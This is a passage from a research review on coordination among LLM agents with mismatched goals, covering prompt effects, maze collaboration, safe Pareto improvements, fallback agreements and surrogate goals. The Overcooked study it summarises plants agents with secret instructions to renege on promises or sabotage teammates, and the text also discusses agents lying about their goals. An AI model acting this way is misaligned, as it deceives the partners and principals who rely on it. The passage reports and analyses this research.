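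Estimates for related models can also conflict. *Decision and Gender Biases in Large Language Models* (2025) fits Fehr and Schmidt's model of inequity aversion to a Gemma model's behaviour in the ultimatum game, where one player proposes a split and both get nothing if the other refuses it. The estimated penalty was 0.454 for each point behind and 0.542 for each point ahead, whereas people usually mind being behind more. At 0.542, a player dividing a fixed sum should share it equally, because giving away a point loses 1 but narrows the lead by two points, which is worth 1.084. Abels and colleagues, however, found almost no concern for equality in Gemma 4. The model versions, games and methods all differ, so a partner could not safely rely on either estimate.

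### The effect of prompts and roles

Instructions can override a model's default goal. Abels and colleagues told models what to care about, using 24 sets of priorities. On a scale from 0 (caring only about one's own payoff) to 1 (caring only about the partner's), models instructed to act at the two extremes averaged 0.05 and 0.93 in the games. Models followed intermediate priorities less closely, and instructions to give money a weight of one third or one half both produced a weight of just under one half. Models told to care only about the environment gave it a weight of 0.99 in one game and 0.42 in another.

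Other changes can shift a model's choices even if they don't mention its goal. When Shi and colleagues limited DeepSeek-V3's explanations to one sentence, its fairness score fell from 0.59 to 0.45 and its efficiency rose. Threatening penalties for inequality and promising rewards for equality each raised fairness by an average of 0.08 across ten models. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) reports that reasoning models gave away more money after a prompt that induced sadness. In *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (2026), Claude had 30 cents to share. It gave nothing in every trial under one description of the recipient and exactly half in every trial under another.

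Wording affects judgements of fairness too. In *Fair Like Us?* (2026), models approved of fewer allocations when asked whether an allocation was "fair" rather than "acceptable", although advanced reasoning models changed less. This wording affects people similarly, but the models' judgements depended more than people's on how much they knew about the other recipients' shares.

A model's role can also affect its answers. When Hosseini and Khanna made the model one of the recipients, it sometimes favoured itself and sometimes sacrificed its own share. People's answers did not change significantly when they were among the recipients.

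Two agents built on the same model could have different team goals because their principals wrote different prompts. Knowing which model a partner runs on is not enough to predict its goal, so an agent has good reason to ask.

### Conversation under a shared goal

Asking only helps if the agents understand each other. Davidson, Fourney and colleagues (2025), in *The Collaboration Gap*, tested this with 32 models and mazes of 6 × 6 cells. Two agents each received a copy of the same maze with about half the cells hidden. Together, the copies showed the whole maze. The agents could talk in any way they liked for up to 50 turns, but both had to agree on every move. Another model then read the conversation and extracted the route, which the researchers scored as follows:

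score = (length of the shortest route − distance still to go) / length of the shortest route

A pair that stopped two steps short of the goal in a maze with an eight-step route would score 0.75.

Each model also solved mazes alone, first with the complete map and then with both partial copies. The second test measures how much of the difficulty comes from combining two maps rather than from working with a partner. About a third of the models did noticeably worse with the partial copies. When paired with copies of themselves, almost all models did worse than they had alone. Small distilled models, which are trained to reproduce a larger model's outputs, often had especially large drops.

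In one failed conversation, a Grok 3 agent gave each position as row then column, and its partner read it as column then row. The agents did not immediately notice the difference because the start, (1,1), and the goal, (5,5), are the same either way. Davidson and colleagues call establishing a shared understanding "grounding". Pairs that did more of it scored higher, even after the researchers accounted for the model family and the length of the route.

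Scores also depended on which agent spoke first. OpenAI's o3 and the weaker GPT-4.1 mini scored 0.77 when o3 opened the conversation and 0.62 when GPT-4.1 mini did. o3 typically opened by defining a coordinate system, describing its map and asking for the missing information. When it spoke second, it partly copied its partner's vaguer style.

The researchers used this finding to help weaker models through a method they call relay inference, in which o3 writes the first message and a weaker model then replaces it. That one message raised scores substantially, even though o3 had seen only half the maze and could not have given away the full route. When two weak models started the conversation, bringing in o3 helped less the longer they had already talked. A willingness to object also helped. In one exchange, Grok 3 mini disputed its partner's mistaken claim about a cell and restated the map,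 and the partner corrected itself.

These failures came from poor communication between agents that shared a goal. Both wanted to reach the same cell, and neither could gain by misleading the other. A clear first message solves the coordinate problem, but the concertgoers would have reason to argue over a message that defined the team's goal. They could also misunderstand each other, since "what is best for us" can reasonably be interpreted in more ways than "(1,2)". The models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may do better.

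### Conversation with a divergent teammate

Heo, Kim and Suh (2026), in *Bad Apples in the Kitchen*, gave one member of a team different aims and let the team talk. Four agents, all running GPT-5.4 mini, made soup for three minutes in a version of Overcooked. They had assigned roles and a shared chat, and they kept cooking while they talked. Player 2's job was to take ingredients to the cutting boards. In three quarters of the episodes, Player 2 also had secret instructions to misbehave in one of three ways, about 30 per cent of the time:

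- The Reneger promises to do a job and then does something else.
- The Misallocator does useful work that belongs to someone else, such as taking over the cook's pot.
- The Disruptor leaves half-prepared ingredients on out-of-the-way tables, so that teammates have further to walk.

The researchers tested these three and an ordinary Player 2 in three kitchens, with two versions of the other agents' instructions. They ran 30 episodes of each combination, 720 in total. The analysis has three stages. Detection covers when a teammate first says that something is wrong. Correction covers what the teammates say about it and whether the team recovers. Calibration covers whether telling agents to watch each other more closely does more good than harm.

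Teams took roughly 30 actions longer to notice the Disruptor than to notice either of the others. The next table shows how often at least one message met each description, and how many soups the team then made.

| | Reneger | Misallocator | Disruptor |
|---|---|---|---|
| A message singled out Player 2 | 90% | 88% | 97% |
| The same message also described the problem | 61% | 54% | 31% |
| The same message also gave an instruction | 12% | 20% | 13% |
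| Average soups if a message singled out Player 2 | 5.9 | 6.2 | 4.7 |
| Average soups if it also described the problem | 6.4 | 6.4 | 5.0 |

Teams singled out the Disruptor most often but recovered little afterwards. They recovered most clearly from the Reneger. Naming the culprit was not enough because nothing in the chat could change what Player 2 did. The other three had to reorganise their own work, which required knowing what had gone wrong in the kitchen.

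With the Reneger, an agent could compare a promise with what happened next, tell the others the true state of the pot and do the job itself. In 48.3 per cent of corrections, the speaker changed its own plan instead of telling Player 2 what to do. With the Disruptor, agents could see that an ingredient was missing, but the move that caused this had happened several steps earlier. In 64 of 90 episodes, they repeated the same request without adding information.

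Heo and colleagues conclude that teams recover only when one message both identifies the teammate and explains the problem. Their evidence is suggestive but not conclusive, because they did not control what the agents said, and a problem that is easy to describe may also be easier to work around. For each kind of misbehaviour, the averages in the last two rows of the table differ by at most half a soup.

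### The cost of looking for a culprit

The ordinary instructions were to point out bottlenecks and question the relevant teammate. The stronger version added instructions to identify the agent causing a breakdown and address it directly.

| Average soups | Ordinary instructions | Stronger instructions |
|---|---|---|
| No divergent member | 8.0 | 5.0 |
| Reneger | 6.7 | 6.5 |
| Misallocator | 5.0 | 6.5 |
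| Disruptor | 2.7 | 4.8 |

The stronger instructions helped with the Disruptor and the Misallocator, but they reduced the output of teams without a divergent member by 37.5 per cent. Agents in those teams treated ordinary delays as somebody's fault. Each accusation interrupted both the speaker and the agent it addressed.

On these figures, if the three kinds of divergent member are equally likely, the stronger instructions add an average of 1.1 soups when a team has a divergent member and lose 3 when it does not. They are therefore worthwhile only if more than about 73 per cent of teams have a divergent member. Even if every such member were a Disruptor, the threshold would be 59 per cent. The exact numbers are uncertain, because the average of 2.7 for the Disruptor is well below the 4.7 that Heo and colleagues report for all three kitchens combined.

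The experiment is also only a partial test of whether conversation can resolve a goal mismatch, because Player 2 was following instructions to misbehave, not a rival idea of what was best for the team. The Misallocator comes closest to a well-meaning partner, since it does useful work and defends its claim to the job, as a person who wants a different role might. But a good argument might change a real partner's mind, and it could not change Player 2's.

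### Sincere and strategic statements

Agents can agree in words and still act differently. The Reneger, which is designed to deceive, accepts a request in the chat and then does something else. Agents can also break an agreement by mistake. For example, the two Grok 3 agents could have agreed to move to (1,2) while meaning different cells.

Whether an agent has a reason to lie depends on the payoffs. In *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents* (2025), four agents each send a one-word message and then choose to hunt a stag or a hare. If all four hunt the stag, they get 10 each. Otherwise, stag hunters get nothing and hare hunters get 3 each. Each agent is prompted to maximise its own score and to consider whether the messages are a trick. But an agent that hunts a hare gets 3 whatever the others do, so it gains nothing by luring them towards the stag. All four also prefer the same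 outcome, so even perfect cooperation would not show that talking resolves goal differences.

In the game with tokens, by contrast, the returns given earlier mean that a selfish agent gains 0.8 for every token it persuades its partner to contribute, whether or not it contributes anything itself. It therefore has a reason to claim that it cares about the total, and its claim would sound the same as a sincere one.

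A statement is more convincing if acting on it would leave the speaker worse off. In the original concert game, a row player who says "we should maximise the total" may simply want to hear Bach. A column player who says the same is arguing for an outcome that gives them a payoff of 1 instead of 2. The column player's statement is therefore better evidence of a sincere team goal, although a column player who expects to meet the same partner again may be hoping for a favour in return.

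A direct test would give two cooperative agents different welfare functions, let them talk, record what they agree and then have them choose separately. Neither Davidson and colleagues nor Heo and colleagues did this. In the concert game, the results could be compared with those of Stastny and colleagues' tit-for-tat agents, which could not talk and got nothing when their welfare functions differed. A second game with new payoffs would show whether the agents had agreed on a goal or only on a concert. If they simply went to whichever concert the first speaker suggested, they would avoid miscoordination in the first game but would still have to settle the same disagreement in the second.

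## Flexible agents, fallback agreements and the risk of exploitation

Partners who disagree about the team's goal can still coordinate if one of them is willing to act on more than one goal. The tit-for-tat agents that kept going to different concerts could not do this, because each had a single fixed welfare function. To solve the problem, Stastny and colleagues propose norm-adaptive policies, which can switch between welfare functions.

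In their definition, a norm consists of the behaviour that complies with it, a rule for detecting violations and a punishment. In the repeated concert game, for example, one norm is that both players always choose Bach and respond to any deviation by continuing to do so. A policy is norm-adaptive if it has at least two norms and chooses among them based on what has happened so far.

### Acting on several welfare functions

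The researchers' norm-adaptive algorithm, amTFT(W), is a version of their tit-for-tat method. W is a set of welfare functions that the agent is willing to follow. The agent works as follows:

1. It picks one function from W, either at random or in order of preference, and plays the cooperative policy for that function.
2. It checks whether its partner is merely following another acceptable function. If so, it picks again from W and does not punish.
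3. If the partner deviates in any other way, the agent treats this as defection and punishes it.

Checking for disagreement before punishing matters because the fixed-function agents had sometimes punished partners that were only trying to be fair.

In the concert game, coordination failed only when the two agents' sets had no function in common. The results were less clear-cut in the bargaining version of the Coin Game. The table gives the normalised scores, where 1 is the best possible.

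| First agent accepts | Second accepts the sum | Second accepts the inequity-averse function | Second accepts both |
|---|---|---|---|
| The sum | 0.82 | 0.12 | 0.69 |
| The inequity-averse function | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Both | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.91 |

Making one agent flexible raised the worst pairing's score from 0.12 to 0.69 or 0.91, depending on which agent it was. But one pair with no common function scored 0.92, so lacking one does not always lead to failure.

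Stastny and colleagues say that adding functions to an agent's set leaves neither player worse off, but they don't account for the time agents spend searching for a match. Two agents that accept only the sum match at once, but an agent that also accepts the inequity-averse function may try that one first. This may be why the score fell from 0.82 to 0.69 when the second agent in such a pair became flexible.

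The search is short if the sets are small. Suppose both agents accept the same k functions, each of which calls for a different plan, and after every mismatch both pick again at random with equal probabilities. They match with probability 1/k in each round, so they can expect k − 1 failed rounds before they match, which is one for two functions and nine for ten. If each agent accepts three functions and they have only one in common, the chance of a match is 1/9 and they can expect eight failed rounds. The random choice is important because, with two functions, agents that both switched after each mismatch would never match.

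Norm-adaptive policies mainly address goal mismatch, and only when agents interact repeatedly. They would not have helped Ana's and Ben's agents, because those agents named their slots only once. The policies could also address some boundary mismatches, since W could contain the summed payoffs of both two members and three, but Stastny and colleagues did not test this. Switching between functions in W would not help partners who disagree about whose actions they can rely on, like the colleagues who tried to move a piano without the third person.

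### How partners can exploit flexibility

Suppose the row player's agent accepts either concert, while the column player's agent accepts only the equal outcome, which gives each player 2. The row agent soon gives way and gets 2 per round, when it would have got 4 if its partner had given way.

Each principal therefore has to decide how flexible its agent should be. A rigid agent accepts only its own principal's favourite concert. The next table assumes that two flexible agents are equally likely to settle on either concert, and it leaves out the rounds lost to searching.

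| | Column's agent: flexible | Column's agent: rigid |
|---|---|---|
| Row's agent: flexible | 3, 1.5 | 2, 2 |
| Row's agent: rigid | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |

The principals' choice between rigid and flexible agents is a version of Chicken. Each does better with a rigid agent if the other's agent is flexible, but two rigid agents get nothing. A rigid agent is the better choice when the chance of meeting another rigid agent is below one third. If both principals choose rigid agents one third of the time, neither can gain by changing, and one encounter in nine fails completely because both agents are rigid.

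Even an unselfish column player can have a reason to be rigid. If they sincerely think the team should raise its smaller payoff, being rigid will get a flexible partner to go along with the outcome they consider best for the team.

Stastny and colleagues show that the tradeoff is general. Agents can do better against a range of partners only by using policies that are not in equilibrium, so a partner can exploit them. In the concert game, rival equilibrium plans limit the row player to 2 and the column player to 1. The flexible pair in the table averages 3 and 1.5, but each principal could gain by switching to a rigid agent.

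An agent can also exploit a flexible partner without being completely rigid, by favouring one function when it picks. Suppose the row agent picks Bach 90 per cent of the time and the column agent picks each concert half the time. They still expect one failed round, but they now settle on Bach nine times out of ten. If the column agent responds by picking Stravinsky 90 per cent of the time, they are again equally likely to settle on either concert, but the chance of a match in each round falls to 18 per cent and the expected number of failed rounds rises to about four and a half.

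### Safe Pareto improvements

Another approach leaves the disagreement in place and reduces the harm it does. Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*, consider principals who trust their agents to play well but cannot predict what the agents will do. A change to the agents' instructions is a safe Pareto improvement if every principal is certain to do at least as well as they would have under the original instructions, so nobody has to estimate how likely each outcome was.

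In their example, two countries want the same desert for its oil. Each appoints a representative, who decides whether to demand the desert or refrain. By default, both countries raise an army, because a country without one is open to invasion. If both then demand the desert, they fight a war.

The countries could instead tell their representatives not to raise an army, and to treat a clash of demands as if it were as bad as a war. They could do this by paying the representatives according to the middle column below.

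| Choices | Original result | Value the representatives are given | Actual result without armies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both demand | −3, −3 | −3, −3 | 1, 1 |
| Only the first demands | 2, 0 | 2, 0 | 2, 0 |
| Both refrain | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

The representatives face the same incentives as before, so they should make the same demands. If they would have started a war, the countries now get 1 each instead of losing 3. In every other case the result is unchanged.

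The argument depends on several conditions. Each country's instruction must apply only if the other gives a matching one, since a country that raised an army against an unarmed neighbour would gain 5 while the neighbour lost 5. The representatives must also ignore any option that is worse than another no matter what the other side does, and they must play games with the same structure in the same way. Oesterheld and Conitzer acknowledge that this last assumption may fail if the options' names matter, as they do when people rely on focal points.

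The countries must also be able to trust each other's instructions. Oesterheld and Conitzer suggest contracts that refer to one another, contracts that take effect only when everyone has signed, or programs on a blockchain that anyone can inspect. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025) bases safe Pareto improvements on commitments that others can verify after the event.

### Applying the idea to the concert game

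Unlike the countries, the concertgoers have no harmless way to clash. In *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026) study when players can replace a game with one that has the same structure and better payoffs. To keep the structure, the players may change each player's payoffs only by multiplying them by a positive number and adding a constant. Without payments between the players, this cannot improve the concert game. Both concerts are efficient, so neither player can gain at one of them unless the other loses. The row player's payoffs of 4 and 2 and the column player's 1 and 2 therefore have to stay the same. A permitted change that keeps two different payoffs the same leaves all of that player's payoffs unchanged, so going to different concerts must still give both players 0.

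If the players can pay each other, Sauerberg and Oesterheld's conditions do allow an improvement. The players first commit to what they will do and pay depending on which concerts they name, and then play the game on paper by naming concerts. One such arrangement, which this report derives from those conditions, halves each of the row player's payoffs and then adds 2.

| Concerts named | Original payoffs | Payoffs with the commitment |
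|---|---|---|
| Both name Bach | 4, 1 | 4, 1 |
| Both name Stravinsky | 2, 2 | 3, 2 |
| They name different concerts | 0, 0 | 2, 0 |

If both name Stravinsky, they go to hear Bach instead, and the row player pays the column player 1. If they name different concerts, they toss a coin to decide whether to hear Stravinsky together or stay at home, and the column player pays the row player 1. In that case, the row player gets 2 on average and the column player gets 0.

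The column player is never worse off than before, but gains nothing and still gets 0 after a disagreement. The arrangement also requires payoffs that the players can exchange one for one, like money. A column player who values equality might reject it, because under an inequity-averse function that subtracts more than one point for each point of difference, payoffs of 2 and 0 score worse than 0 and 0. Safe Pareto improvements never lower any principal's payoff, but a team goal that penalises inequality heavily can still rank the result lower.

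In tests on randomly generated two-player games, Sauerberg and Oesterheld found that payments made such improvements much more common but also tended to make it harder for players to agree on which one to adopt, since payments can shift gains from one player to the other.

### Fallback agreements

A simpler arrangement changes only what happens after a failure. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) studies agents that are computer programs able to read each other's code. In its example, two principals want to meet, and each deploys a program to choose a time slot.

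| | Program 2: slot 1 | Program 2: slot 2 | Program 2: slot 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program 1: slot 1 | 3, 1 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Program 1: slot 2 | 0, 0 | 1, 3 | 0, 0 |
| Program 1: slot 3 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

Each principal expects the other's program to give way to one that always insists, so both deploy programs that insist, and they don't meet. To avoid this, each principal can place the original program inside a renegotiation program:

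1. The program checks whether its partner is also a renegotiation program. If not, it plays as it originally would have.
2. If so, it works out what the two original programs would do together.
3. If the result is inefficient and both renegotiation programs propose the same improvement, it does its part of that improvement. Otherwise, it follows the original plan.

Here the improvement could be to meet in slot 3 whenever the original programs would choose different slots. Each side would then get 1 instead of 0, and any agreement on slot 1 or slot 2 would stand. The principals still disagree about which of those two slots is better.

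They might also disagree about the fallback. DiGiovanni and colleagues therefore let each program specify a set of acceptable fallbacks, which can depend on its partner's program. If the sets overlap, a shared rule selects an efficient outcome from the overlap. Under certain assumptions, each principal is willing to include enough fallbacks to guarantee that both receive at least the lowest payoff they could get from any efficient outcome. In this example, that payoff is 1 for each principal.

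In the concert game, that guarantee is 2 for the row player and 1 for the column player, the same as the limits for rival equilibrium plans. A lottery with equal chances of Bach, Stravinsky and staying at home would give the players these averages. A fair coin toss between the concerts would be better for both, at 3 and 1.5. But each player would then gain by refusing to give way, with the row player getting 3 instead of 2 and the column player 1.5 instead of 1. Under the three-way lottery, each player would get the same average from failing to agree as from giving way.

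These results depend on strong conditions. The programs must be able to read each other's code and verify its form, and everyone must know the payoffs. Each principal must also believe that others will not treat its program more harshly for offering to renegotiate.

### Whether fallbacks lead to higher demands

A fallback can make principals more demanding even if they never get more from it than from giving way. In the scheduling example, a program that insists on its principal's favourite slot gets 3 if its partner gives way and 1 if both insist. A program that gives way never gets more than 1. With the fallback, insisting carries no risk, so neither principal has a reason to give way.

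Suppose that without a fallback, the principals would have met in slot 1 or slot 2 four times out of five. Their payoffs total 4 when they do, so the average total is 3.2. The fallback raises it to 3.6 if their demands stay the same. But if both now insist every time, they always meet in slot 3 and the total is 2. The fallback is a safe improvement on what the same original programs would have done without it, but the principals might have written different programs if they had expected no fallback.

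DiGiovanni, in *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, distinguishes two safeguards against this. Participation independence means that an agent makes the same demands as it would have made if its partner had refused the arrangement. Foreknowledge independence means that it makes the same demands as it would have made if it had known in advance that its partner would refuse. For example, an agent might demand 60 per cent of a resource whether or not its partner takes part, but would have demanded only 50 per cent if it had known from the start that the partner would refuse. This agent meets only the first condition. Researchers have not settled whether the second condition is necessary, but the calculation above shows how much may depend on it.

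The desert arrangement is less vulnerable to this problem because the representatives still have as much reason to avoid a clash as they had to avoid a war. The slot 3 fallback, by contrast, removes the penalty for insisting. A principal choosing between them faces a tradeoff because there may be no arrangement that preserves every incentive, as in the concert game without payments.

Fallbacks can address boundary mismatch as well as goal mismatch, if the disputed party does not lose from them. In the repair example, A and B could agree to toss a coin whenever they name different times. On average, they would get 2.5 each and C would get 2, instead of everyone getting nothing, and A and B would not have to agree on whether C belongs to the team. In the version of Hi-Lo where a third party loses 3 if both players choose Hi, a fallback to Lo would be safe under either view of the team, while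 a fallback to Hi would be safe only for partners who leave the third party out.

The usual definition protects only the players. Sauerberg and Oesterheld describe a scheme in which the players sell an outsider a security that pays out when the game goes badly. The players are certain to gain from the sale, but the outsider is making an ordinary bet and may lose money.

### Agreeing on the goal and members before deployment

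Principals could avoid the search, the exploitation and the fallback by settling the team's goal before they deploy their agents. In the concert game, they could agree to maximise the total and have the row player pay the column player 1. Both players would go to Bach, and after the payment the row player would have 3 and the column player 2. A fair coin toss would also give the row player 3 on average, but the column player only 1.5.

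Agreement is difficult because each player will compare the proposed deal with what they expect to get without it. If the row player expects to hear Bach, worth 4, and the column player expects to hear Stravinsky, worth 2, their expectations total 6. No outcome totals more than 5, so no agreement can satisfy both, even with payments between them. Sauerberg and Oesterheld point out that players may also pretend to expect their favourite outcome to get better terms. Safe Pareto improvements avoid this obstacle because the players need not agree on what would have happened.

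Agreement should be easier if the principals don't yet know which role they will have. Suppose two companies expect their agents to play each side of the concert game equally often. Always choosing Bach would earn each company an average of 2.5 per game, and always choosing Stravinsky would earn 2. Both companies would then prefer to add their payoffs, as long as they measure them in the same unit.

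An agreement on the goal does not resolve a boundary mismatch unless it also names the members. A and B would have to specify whether and how much C's payoff counts, and whose actions the plan relies on. If they agree to leave C out, they will both choose X and their repairs will work, but C will get nothing. The agreement prevents miscoordination between the people who make it, even if it is unfair to others.

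Proposals from 2025 and 2026 deal more with the rules of play than with a shared goal. In Sauerberg and Oesterheld's proposal, players make joint commitments before the game. *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria* (2025) suggests using safe improvements to compare sets of rules that each allow several equilibria. The operator of a marketplace for AI agents could use this comparison to choose its rules without predicting how the agents would settle their disagreements. Both approaches take the list of players as given, so neither provides a way to decide who belongs to the team.

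Another approach is to change the agents' goals. DiGiovanni describes surrogate goals, which an agent adopts so that others will direct their threats at something its principal does not really value. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché et al., 2026) applies the idea to agents built on language models. Surrogate goals can make a failed negotiation less harmful, but the partners may still disagree about which outcome is best for the team or who its members are.

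Commitments made too early can also do harm. In an example from DiGiovanni's agenda, two AI systems each bind a successor to demand 60 per cent of a resource before either can verify what the other did. The demands are incompatible, and neither successor can back down. A developer might also rule out surrogate goals by accident, through a blanket ban on an AI system changing its values without human approval. DiGiovanni plans to test whether current models recommend commitments that would prevent a safe Pareto improvement later. He reports that, anecdotally, models have mostly been poor at reasoning about safe Pareto improvements, even when given a lot of background material.
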